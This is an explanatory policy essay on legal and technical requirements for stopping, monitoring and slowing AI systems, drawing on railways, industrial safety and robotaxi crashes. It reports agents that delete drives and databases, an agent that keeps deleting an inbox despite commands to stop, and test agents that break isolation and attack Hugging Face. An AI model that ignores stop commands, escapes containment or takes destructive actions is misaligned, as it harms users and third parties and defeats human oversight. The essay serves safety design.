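# Requiring AI systems to be stoppable, visible and slowed where errors are costly

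## What it means to require that an AI system can be stopped, seen and slowed

A law, technical standard or contract can require that an AI system be interruptible, visible and slowed down if its mistakes can do serious or lasting harm. These requirements apply while the system is running. AI systems already steer cars, move money, read medical scans, help run industrial plants and carry out office work through their users' own accounts. Proposals to pause AI development are different because halting the training of new models would leave all the systems already in use running.

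A system is interruptible if an authorised person or device can pause, redirect or stop it while it is running. A familiar example is the emergency button on a machine. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists wires, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as stop devices, all of which a person activates with a single action. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities already under way, takes the red button beside an escalator as the simplest case. Anyone can see the hazard, nobody needs permission to press the button, and stopping is generally safe. Much of the difficulty with AI arises because one or more of these conditions do not hold.

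An AI system is visible if the people concerned can tell that it is acting, what it is doing and what state it is in. For example, a dashboard lamp lights up when adaptive cruise control is keeping the car's distance from the one ahead. A driver who wrongly believes that the system is on may not brake. The people concerned can also include those who never chose to use the system, such as someone who receives an email from it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used AI products that act on their users' behalf. For 21 of them, they found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI.

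A mandatory slowdown is a built-in delay, speed limit or required pause that a system's user cannot simply skip. For example, a bank might wait a day before releasing a large payment to a new recipient, so that a customer who notices the fraud that evening can still cancel. A fixed wait like this, between the decision to act and when the action takes effect, is called a hold.

These properties work badly alone. A stop button is little use to someone who can't tell that anything is wrong, and holding a payment is only an annoyance if nobody checks it while it waits. Slowing a system down can also make up for the limits of stopping it. Physics determines how long a train takes to stop, as Perez points out, and no rule can shorten that time. But a rule can limit the train's speed and set a minimum gap between trains, so that the brakes can stop the train soon enough for the hazard.

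Legislators have written requirements like these since the nineteenth century. The UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board of Trade, a government department, order companies to fit continuous brakes to passenger trains. In the United States, where trains often depended on brakemen doing the dangerous work of operating hand brakes, Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* on 2 March 1893. From 1 January 1898, the act barred railways in interstate commerce from running a train unless enough of its cars had power brakes for the engineer to "control its speed" from the locomotive, with a penalty of $100 for each violation. Congress set the minimum at half the cars in 1903, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, raised it to 85 per cent in 1910. In the twentieth century, similar duties reached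 chemical plants, where trained operators have to shut down reactions in a set order. In March 2019, the US aviation regulator barred the Boeing 737 MAX from American airspace within days of the model's second crash. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 extended the idea to AI with a provision that high-risk systems have a "stop" button or something similar.

### What "required" adds to a feature

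A requirement for an emergency stop has to make it something people can rely on, rather than a feature a manufacturer happened to fit. The 1889 Act is a good guide to what that takes, because the UK Parliament listed what it wanted from a train brake. The driver and the guards both had to be able to apply it. It had to act at once, work on every vehicle of the train, and come on by itself if its continuous action along the train failed. It also had to be used in regular daily operation, and its parts had to be durable and easy to maintain.

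A feature that lets people stop an AI system, see what it is doing or slow it down must be present at all times, and people must be able to find it. Neither the system nor a hurried user must be able to remove it, and someone must have tested it.

A permanent emergency stop is already the norm for machinery. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, requires the function to be available and operational at all times and to take priority over the machine's other functions, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard. The standard excludes machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. AI products are less consistent. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 products they reviewed, while four others run on their own and have no documented stop. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop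 every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues read documents and did not test the products, so the four may have undocumented stops, but those would be of little more use to an operator who had to find them in an emergency.

Escalator stop buttons were once hard to find too. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise them because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. According to Perez, it ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. The officials' worry was reasonable, and any rule that makes a stop conspicuous also has to address misuse.

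Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people tend to tire of clicking "approve" and stop paying close attention. Users can also turn off all the prompts with one setting, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations and gave a name containing the word "dangerously". The prompts are sensible, but they stop working as a safeguard once the user is in a hurry. A rule would have to specify who may turn them off and for which actions they must stay on. It would also have to prevent the system from turning them off itself, a problem railway inspectors did not face with train brakes.

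The British clause about daily use took care of part of the testing with very little extra effort, because a driver who brakes at every station is likely to discover a bad brake during a routine stop. An emergency stop that nobody uses for years can develop a fault without anyone noticing, and a stop for an AI system may well be like that unless someone schedules a trial.

### The people and the parts

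An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools and accounts, over many steps, with limited supervision. For example, an agent can send an email that an ordinary chatbot would only draft. The test Staufer and colleagues used for inclusion in their index gives a fair idea of the threshold. A product must reliably make at least three tool calls by itself in pursuit of a broadly stated goal, and it must be able to change things on a computer, not just read them.

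It helps to distinguish an agent's model from the program that runs it. Perez explains that the model only produces a request, such as to send a message. The program holds the account and passwords and carries out the request. Whatever text the model produces, people can still halt the action by conventional means, such as closing the account or revoking the password. Stopping is often most practical outside the model, which a drafter will overlook if they think of the stop as something that happens inside it.

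The provider is the firm that supplies an AI system or model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. A system can have more than one provider. HubSpot, a business software firm, offers agents called Breeze that run only on OpenAI's models, and the customer sets them up and chooses whether their actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues note that the platform provider cannot foresee every way its customers will use such an agent, while the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The overseer is the person assigned to watch a system and intervene. This is usually someone on the deployer's staff, whose powers depend on what all of these firms built and allowed.

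A safe state is a condition in which a halted system does no further harm. An escalator's safe state is standing still, but a chemical plant holds heat and pressure that an abrupt halt can release. Similarly, a halted software agent can leave behind scheduled tasks, instructions already sent and half-changed records. Undoing these effects is called rollback, and it is a separate task from stopping the agent. None of the forty AI laws, standards and company policies that Perez surveyed defines a safe state for an agent, so developers who follow them have to guess what it is.

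An override is a human decision that replaces or reverses the system's output without necessarily stopping the system. For example, a loan officer can approve an applicant whom the software turned down, but the software will score the next applicant in the same way. The override is enough if the error is limited to that one case, but if the software itself is faulty, the officer has to stop it or keep correcting the same error.

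Some overseers approve each action before it happens, while others only watch and step in when they see trouble. Staufer and colleagues use a five-step scale of the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The move from approver to observer matters most for a stopping rule because it changes what happens when the human does nothing. The system waits if an approver leaves the room, but carries on if an observer does. Railways long ago set rules for what a missing signal means. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no further signal had to treat the absence as a danger signal.

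As users of AI agents gain experience, they seem to shift from approving each action to watching the agent work. According to Anthropic figures circulated by CFA UK, a British body for investment professionals, new users of Claude Code auto-approved all its actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so the shift need not mean neglect. For routine programming, watching may be a better use of attention than approving every action. But when users rely on watching, it matters much more how well they can see what the agent is doing and stop it.

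### A device, a duty and a power

Public debate tends to call all of this a "kill switch", but a drafter has to separate the different things that phrase covers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a device, the software firm Salesforce's Agent Kill Switch, with which an operator can halt a single request, an agent or a company's entire account. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that would oblige large AI firms to maintain a shutdown capability and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order its use.

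When sorting AI laws and standards, Perez makes a distinction worth adopting between a device, a duty and a power. The device is a built-in means of halting the system. The duty requires a firm to keep the device working and to use it when the conditions for a stop arise. The power lets a public authority order a stop whether or not the firm agrees.

A stopping device, a duty to have one, and the power to order a stop can each exist without the others. In 1893 the U.S. Congress required every train to have such a device, but gave no official the power to halt a particular train. The order grounding the 737 MAX relied almost entirely on the power to order a stop. It needed no special device, since an airline can always leave an aircraft on the ground.

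The available means of stopping an AI system can be poorly suited to the task. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no means of sorting its users by nationality, Perez reports, so it withdrew both models from everyone, a much broader cutoff than the order called for. Full access did not return until 1 July. The government had to use export controls because no American law on AI gave it the power to stop a running system.

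If a rule requires only that an AI system have a stop button, nobody is obliged to press it. Adding a duty to press it helps, but the decision then rests with a firm that earns money for as long as the system runs. A public authority's power to order a stop is also of little use on its own if no one is able to carry out the order.

### Why AI raises the question again

Speed is the most obvious reason a stop button may not be enough. Perez describes a scenario in which a trading agent sells off a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Even a working stop button would not help the owner, who learns of the trades only after they are complete.

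An agent's program and the model it calls usually run on servers belonging to different firms, and the agent acts on services run by still others. There is no single plug to pull, as Axios puts it. Perez counts at least six places where someone could halt an agent, but halting it at any one of them would not stop everything. The railways had a milder form of this problem, because cars from one line travelled in another line's trains. The U.S. Congress dealt with it by allowing a railway that had fitted its own cars with brakes to refuse any car whose brakes would not work with them. Perez found no AI instrument that provides for a halt at several places at once.

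Scale makes both problems worse, as an incident in July 2026 suggests. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to Perez, the agents found a way to exchange messages and broke out to the open internet, and 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A test with reduced safeguards is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen in ordinary use. Still, the first failure here was one of visibility, because OpenAI, which was best placed to shut the agents down at their source, was slow to learn that they were the cause.

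Perez sees the incident as a sign of a deeper difference from older machines, because a capable agent can work out how the stop operates and act against it, while a train resists stopping only through its momentum. Experimenters have deliberately produced this behaviour many times, but in one set of more realistic trials it was among the less common failures. A rule should therefore provide for it without treating it as typical.

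A more common problem is that often nobody is watching. Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from the firm Browser Use, that give the user no way to intervene once a task has begun. Six of the business platforms in their index can run agents that start work when triggered by an event, such as an incoming email, with no human involved while the task runs. A station escalator usually has passers-by who can press the stop button. An agent that starts on an email at three in the morning does not, so the rule has to name the person or device responsible for stopping it.

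## Deciding when errors are costly enough to impose the requirements

Most AI errors do little harm. A chatbot's bad restaurant recommendation does not justify a stop button that somebody has to maintain and test. A rule therefore needs a threshold. To set it, drafters have to estimate how much harm a system could do before anyone stops it.

### What makes an error costly

How serious an error is depends on how severe the harm is, whether anyone can undo it, how fast the system acts, how many people the error affects and how long it takes to show. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents and chatbots. We can't use public reports to estimate how common each kind of failure is, but they include a clear example of most of these factors.

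Severity is the harm a single wrong action does. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a method for testing agents, separates it from scale, the number of people or records the action touches. A $500 transfer and a $500,000 transfer differ in severity, while sending the same leaked password to a thousand people instead of one changes only the scale. A drafter who looks only at severity could overlook a system that makes small errors that affect many people.

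An error in a routine task can cause a serious loss if it can't be undone. One user asked Google's Antigravity, a programming agent, to clear a project's temporary files. It deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Even where an "undo" exists, it may not restore everything. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever took the action can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the last condition even if the sender can delete the stored copy.

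An agent's speed determines whether a person has any chance to step in. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in the programming tool Cursor that deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another of their cases, the main problem was the number of people affected. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent, so they could not watch or stop it.

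How late an error is discovered is the easiest factor to overlook, because nothing seems wrong at first. An agent from Lovable, a service that builds apps, wrote an access check that let in the people it was supposed to block. The flaw went out unnoticed in more than 170 apps. Assigning someone to watch the agent does not reliably catch such errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. Perez adds the case of an assistant that drifts from its task in small steps that each look reasonable.

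### Estimating exposure

Exposure is the loss a fault can cause before the system is stopped. For a system that repeats the same kind of action, a simple estimate is:

exposure = actions per minute × share that are wrong × loss per wrong action × time to stop

The time to stop runs from the start of the fault until the system stops acting, so it includes detection, decision and halting.

In a hypothetical case, a company's AI agent makes 20 payments a minute. A fault makes one payment in four wrong, and each wrong payment loses €500, so the company loses €2,500 a minute. Staff need 10 minutes to detect the fault, 5 to decide what to do and 1 to halt the agent. The exposure over those 16 minutes is €40,000.

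| Change to the payments agent | Exposure |
|---|---|
| No change | €40,000 |
| Halting is instant | €37,500 |
| Detection takes 2 minutes | €20,000 |
| A speed limit of 5 payments a minute | €10,000 |
| 2-minute detection and the speed limit | €5,000 |

Interruptibility shortens the time needed to halt the agent. It can also shorten the time needed to decide to halt it, if the overseer is allowed to pause the agent without asking a manager. Visibility shortens the time needed to detect an error and gives the overseer information for that decision. A speed limit reduces the number of actions the agent takes per minute. A hold reduces the loss per wrong action because staff can, for example, cancel a payment before it goes out. None of these measures reduces how often the agent makes errors, which depends on how well its developers built it.

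In this example a perfect stop button saves only €2,500, because most of the delay comes before anyone presses it. The speed limit saves €30,000, but it also delays correct payments, which may be unacceptable to a company that needs to make 20 payments a minute.

The delay may also be longer than sixteen minutes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from public information that automated monitors at leading AI firms check an agent's work within about 30 minutes of its completion. Human reviewers then have another 30 minutes to dismiss the alert or pause the agent. In that hour, the payments agent could lose about €150,000. Many simultaneous alerts could also overwhelm the small number of reviewers. If nobody noticed the errors until the accounts department checked the books 24 hours later, the exposure would exceed €3.6 million.

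The estimate treats 80 wrong payments of €500 as equivalent to one of €40,000, although a company might absorb the total more easily than 80 households could absorb €500 each. Where the harm is injury, counting the people hurt is better than converting their injuries into euros. The formula is also of little use when one action does all the damage, as with the nine-second deletion, because the full loss has happened by the time anyone detects the action.

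*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that if a harm is irreversible and larger than the firm is prepared to bear, detecting or reversing errors is not enough. The agent should lack permission to cause the harm, or the action should go through a separate process with its own authorisation. A drafter should therefore consider the worst single action as well as the exposure per fault.

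### Three ways to draw the line

A legal list of high-risk sectors or uses is the most familiar approach, and the EU's AI Act relies on one. The great advantage of a list is that it can cover systems that take no action themselves. Credit-scoring software only produces a number, but that number can lead a lender to reject a creditworthy applicant. A list also works well for machines that are dangerous almost wherever they operate. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scoring scheme for organisations that build their own agents, puts self-driving vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation in its high-risk tier.

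A list of covered uses works poorly for general-purpose tools. Antigravity wiped a drive during ordinary programming, a use few legislators would think to list. A list can also treat very different systems in the same sector alike, such as a bank's tool for drafting summaries of earnings calls and its tool for wiring money. Sector rules can have gaps too. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, point out that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models leaves out generative and agentic AI. A payments agent at an American bank would fall outside that guidance, even though banking is closely supervised.

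The second approach is to regulate actions such as deleting records, paying money, prescribing drugs or releasing energy, whoever runs the system. This would have covered Antigravity's deletion. Several schemes published in 2026 grade agents by their actions. Hsu and colleagues, in a working draft, propose twelve classes of action, ranging from reading data to moving funds to creating further agents. On actions alone, they rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, gives each kind of action a weight for irreversibility, such as 0 for reading, 0.80 for an external email, 0.90 for a committed payment and 1 for a permanent deletion.

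The schemes differ on which actions are worst. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) uses a seven-level scale that ranks an irreversible action affecting only the user below any action that reaches another person. The insurance weights rank permanent deletion above an external email. For a public rule, Owiredu-Ashley's order seems better, since the user at least chose to run the agent.

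Action rules also need more detail than a list of verbs. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) grades each request by its contents as well as by the tool it uses, because the same command may delete a few selected items or everything. Amounts matter too. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A rule that covered all payments would treat that purchase like a six-figure transfer. Naming effects is also safer than naming tools. In one of Owiredu-Ashley's tests, the experimenter had removed the agent's email tool, but the agent still sent an attacker's message in a calendar invitation.

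A drafter can't count on agents to take more care as the stakes rise. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models with planted requests, including some from people other than the user. The agents carried out about 45 per cent of those requests when money or passwords were at stake, and about 46 per cent when the change was reversible.

Even a detailed rule based on actions misses harm that builds up from steps that look harmless. The insurance scheme gives a weight of only 0.10 to writing to a version-controlled file, whose earlier versions remain available, but Lovable's agent exposed more than 170 apps by writing code.

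The third approach sets a threshold by size, such as the cost of developing a model or the firm's revenue. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, which is aimed at large AI firms, takes this approach. Size is fairly easy to check, and a large provider can often halt many agents at their source. A size threshold would cover a case like the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI controlled all the agents involved. It can miss an agent that someone runs privately, such as one described by Wang and colleagues. That agent, built on the open-source program OpenClaw, began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox and carried on despite repeated commands to stop. Size is also a poor guide to how much is at risk, since the payments agent would put the same €40,000 at risk in a company of ten people or ten thousand.

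The best main test is probably whether a system takes actions itself rather than only recommending them. A short list of uses can then cover systems whose recommendations do harm by themselves, such as credit scoring. Size thresholds are most useful for duties that only a large provider can carry out, such as cutting off a faulty model for all customers at once.

### Evasion and overreach

Firms could avoid the requirements by overstating how closely people supervise their agents. A company might claim that a person approves every payment when an employee actually clicks "approve" all day without reading. Hsu and colleagues therefore classify an agent by its logs instead of the firm's description. The agent counts as supervised if reviewers take time, edit some proposals and reject others, but moves to a more autonomous tier if they accept proposals reflexively. The firm can also occasionally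 insert harmless but incorrect proposals to test how many its reviewers catch.

Firms could still split one risky system into several that each look safe. One agent might retrieve the data, a second prepare a payment and a third submit it. Hsu and colleagues would therefore assess the combined system. Exposure should also be measured across all the agents, because four that share a fault and each make five payments a minute are as dangerous as one that makes twenty.

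A rule also needs a default for anything that nobody has classified. Waghmare and Sufi put unknown tools in the most restrictive of their five classes, which gives firms a reason to supply evidence. Their results also suggest that some disputes over classification will be in good faith. Their draft ratings differed from the toolmakers' own safety labels for 118 of 481 tools. The makers' labels were sometimes stricter, and would have required approval for 41 tools that did not need it under the draft ratings. They would have waived it for 20 that did. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI, only 75 of the resulting ratings matched the originals. Regulators should expect to publish worked examples and settle close cases.

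The opposite objection is that a broad list will burden harmless uses with too much procedure. How serious this is depends heavily on which actions the list covers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8 per cent of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. That suggests a rule limited to irreversible actions would leave most work unaffected, although Anthropic's own model classified the actions, each in isolation, and nearly half the traffic was software engineering. Waghmare and Sufi tested a more cautious rule on recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, mostly simulated office and customer-service tasks. It would have required approval 1,904 times, or for about 22 per cent of the agents' actions.

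Frequent approval prompts could make people less careful while appearing to make them safer, because users quickly tire of approving things. It makes more sense to match the requirement to the risk. Nearly every agent can easily keep a record of what it does, but holds should apply only to actions that are hard to undo and large enough to matter. Firms should also face lighter requirements if they make actions reversible, for example by saving a copy of a file before an agent edits it. However, restoring that copy can't recall information that has already left the company, and it may erase a colleague's later work.

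### When stopping is itself dangerous

Stopping some systems can do more harm than the fault that prompted the stop. A patient who depends on a ventilator may die if it stops. An aircraft's flight-control software can't safely shut down in mid-air, and if the software that assigns ambulances goes down, callers wait until dispatchers can take over. Perez imagines an agent that diverts power from the desalination plants supplying most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent would not restart the plants, and restoring their output would take days.

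An overseer should stop a system when the expected loss from letting it run is greater than the loss from stopping it. Suppose that halting the payments agent costs €2,000 in late fees and staff time. If an alarm is genuine, taking five minutes to decide loses another €12,500. Halting at once is worthwhile if the chance of a real fault is above 16 per cent, even though most such halts could be false alarms. The same reasoning gives a very different answer for a ventilator, because halting it on a false alarm could kill the patient.

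How dangerous it is to stop a system depends on what takes over. Disconnecting a faulty ventilator is far less dangerous when a trained nurse with a manual resuscitator is at the bedside. If stopping a system would be dangerous, a rule should therefore require a fallback before the system enters service. Exempting the system would leave people with no good option when it fails.

Delays need the same scrutiny. Delaying every ambulance assignment would make all callers wait to catch a few mistakes, so a clear display and a quick override would serve dispatchers better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) discusses a similar problem in computer security, where a system may have to isolate a machine that is leaking data before anyone can approve the action. It proposes that an accountable person decide in advance which actions the system may take at full speed. Those actions must be reversible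 within a time the organisation can tolerate, and staff review them afterwards. Any other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait for approval, the system can't take it.

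## Specifying a safe stop for vehicles, plants and medical devices

A fallback is useful only if it is described in enough detail for an engineer to build and an inspector to check. Machine builders have written such descriptions for decades, and much of their work also applies to AI-controlled machines.

### What machine safety already requires

ISO 13850, one of two international standards that divide the subject, covers the emergency stop itself, which a person starts with a single action. The stop takes priority over the machine's other functions, but IDEC, a maker of industrial switches, explains that it must leave other protective functions working, such as those that free a trapped person or put out a fire. The machine must then stay stopped until an operator deliberately resets the switch.

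IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, covers how the machine comes to rest. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* applies its three categories to a robot arm:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the arm to a controlled halt and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the arm to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

A category 0 stop is often not the safest option. Each joint of the robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may swing off its programmed path, according to *Glossaries*, a robot manual's glossary on ManualsLib. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path. Leuze, which makes safety sensors, warns that gravity can also make a vertical axis without a brake drop, even after its compressed air has been shut down safely.

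Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that the choice should follow from a risk assessment and from what the machine has to do. A good first question is what would happen if the power failed. If the machine would quickly come to rest, category 0 is the simplest choice and leaves the least to go wrong. If something would fall, swing or keep spinning, the machine probably needs power to stop safely, which suggests category 1. A heavy saw blade, for example, can coast for many seconds after a power cut, but a powered motor can brake it.

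Category 1 relies on a controller to bring the machine to rest, and the controller may be the part that has gone wrong. This is a serious weakness when an AI model runs the machine, so it is probably best to leave the model out of the stop altogether. A separate, simpler controller can bring the machine to rest along a fixed path, and a timer can cut the power if that takes too long.

A category 2 stop is for ordinary pauses. wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out in an emergency and allows it only for a change of operating mode. The motors still have power, so someone reaching into the machine to clear a jam could be injured.

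One machine may need more than one kind of stop. Perez describes an escalator's "glide stop", which brings the steps gently to rest within 60 inches so that riders don't pitch forward. The emergency button stops the steps at once and can injure riders, a risk worth taking if the steps have caught someone's clothing.

Leuze ranks even a well-designed emergency stop below guards and safer construction, because a person has to trigger it. A drafter should not let a manufacturer leave off a guard just because the machine has an emergency stop.

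### Shutting down a process plant in order

Cutting the power does little to make a chemical plant safe if the danger is in the material. In a simplified reactor, two liquids react and give off heat. One pump feeds in one of the liquids, a stirrer mixes them, and another pump circulates cooling water to carry the heat away. If someone cuts the power to the whole unit to prevent a release, the feed stops, but so do the stirrer and the cooling pump. The liquids already in the vessel keep reacting. As they heat up they react faster, which heats them further. The pressure rises until a relief valve opens or the vessel bursts, releasing the chemicals.

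An orderly shutdown of the same reactor could go like this:

1. Close the feed valve, so that no more of the liquid enters.
2. Keep the stirrer running and turn the cooling water up to full flow.
3. Wait until the reaction has died down and the temperature is below a set limit.
4. Let the pressure down slowly, through equipment that burns or absorbs the gas.
5. Close the valves between the reactor and the rest of the plant.
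6. Switch off the stirrer, and then the cooling.

A plant's shutdown sequence depends on its chemistry, so legislators can't write one that suits every site. Perez explains that US rules instead require written procedures and assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Even when a court halts work because of an imminent danger, federal law provides for it to cease "in a safe and orderly manner".

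If operators do not respond to an alarm in time, a safety instrumented system should act without them. It consists of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves, and brings the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. Technical standards set out which conditions the system has to detect, how it should respond and how reliable it has to be. If the system fails too, relief valves and physical containment provide further protection.

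Engineers commonly design this system so that losing power or a signal drives the plant towards its safe state. In the example, a spring would push the feed valve shut and the cooling valve open, and only a live signal could hold them in any other position. A cut cable would then have the same effect as a command to shut down. A feed valve that needed a signal to close could stay open during a fire, when closing it is urgent. The cooling pump still needs a backup power supply, because a spring can't keep it running. A loose wire can also shut down a plant that is running normally. Perez notes that this design is the dominant practice in the industry, although IEC 61511, the standard for these systems, does not require it.

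This protects against a missing signal but not against a false one. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI system that helps to run a plant should therefore be unable to change the safety controllers' settings.

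People can also misread a trigger that works. In 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded in the control room of DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas. The alarms didn't indicate the cause of the pressure, and staff attributed it to water in the vent pipes, a familiar problem and a plausible explanation. The cause was actually liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

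### Where a driverless car should stop

A car can't run anyone over while standing still, but stopping doesn't remove every risk. The usual term for a car's safe state is the "minimal risk condition". BSI, the British standards body, defines this in *Minimal risk condition* (2020) as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't complete its trip. BSI's first version, five months earlier, referred to a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. BSI was right to weaken the claim. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the condition need not be the least risky one available, despite its name.

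ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for the manoeuvres that bring an automated vehicle to a safe stop, treats a straight stop and an in-lane stop as the two simplest types. But another driver may hit a car stopped in a fast lane after dark. A car stopped on a narrow street can hold up an ambulance, and one stopped on a level crossing is in the path of a train.

Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2022) gives a car on a wide shoulder with its emergency flashers on as an example of a minimal risk condition. It also distinguishes a stop that is reasonable for the car and its location from the best stop a damaged system can still manage, and a rule should do the same. If a car has lost its steering, braking in its lane may be the right response, but the system has still failed to reach a reasonable condition. Without this distinction, a company could count every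 car stranded in traffic as safely stopped.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Koopman used two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
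|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software reacts to a slipping wheel and starts to slow the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for as much as 100 feet if her trapped body had not made the wheel slip.

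Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, its software chose between pulling out of traffic and staying put, based on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. It classified this collision as a side impact and pulled over. Cruise recalled the software on 950 units and estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise said a car with the updated software would have remained stationary.

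The technical investigators found no hardware or software fault in the usual sense, such as a worn part or a crashed program, although a mapping error contributed to the dragging. The design let a car decide within a fraction of a second that it was safe to move after hitting something it could not identify. After an emergency stop, an industrial robot would have had to wait for a person to reset it.

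Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for the remote staff, who could see and hear what had happened within about five seconds. He adds that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves. That condition would have been hard to meet, because the car's own body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. But if the sensors can't locate everyone, the car can stay where it is. When emergency crews arrived, about eight minutes after the crash, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still.

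Koopman suspects that the car was designed to drive off so soon partly because earlier robotaxis had been heavily criticized for blocking traffic. The investigation reports do not establish this, but it is plausible, and a rule that punished only blocked roads would create the same incentive.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem two years later. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes it first sends a remote worker a request for confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which added to the congestion.

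While they waited for an answer, cars stood in junctions and traffic lanes. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalls of two minutes or longer. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), from the city's transport agency, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". The number does seem to have been small, but a 40-minute ambulance delay can seriously harm a patient.

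Waiting for a human is a reasonable fallback for one car at a confusing junction, but it failed here because the power cut affected many cars at once. In March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the United States, or one for every 43. If 500 cars sent a request at the same moment and each answer took a minute, the last cars would wait about seven minutes, even if all 70 operators dealt with nothing else. Hiring more operators would shorten the wait, but they still couldn't help cars they couldn't reach. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks.

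Some robotaxis were also blocking others, Stanford CIS observes, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is hard for a system that treats every car as independent. Railways have long had to plan for this, because stopping one train affects the trains behind it. Waymo eventually used something like a plant's sequenced shutdown. It suspended the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

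Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce the backlog, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had added out of caution. A regulator should ask for evidence that the cars cross safely without those checks and no longer block the road.

The two cases suggest that drafters should, by default, require a car that may have hit a person to stay put until a human has checked. Other stopped cars should clear the lane if they can do so safely, without waiting for a reply from someone who may be dealing with hundreds of other cars.

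### How police and firefighters can halt or move a car

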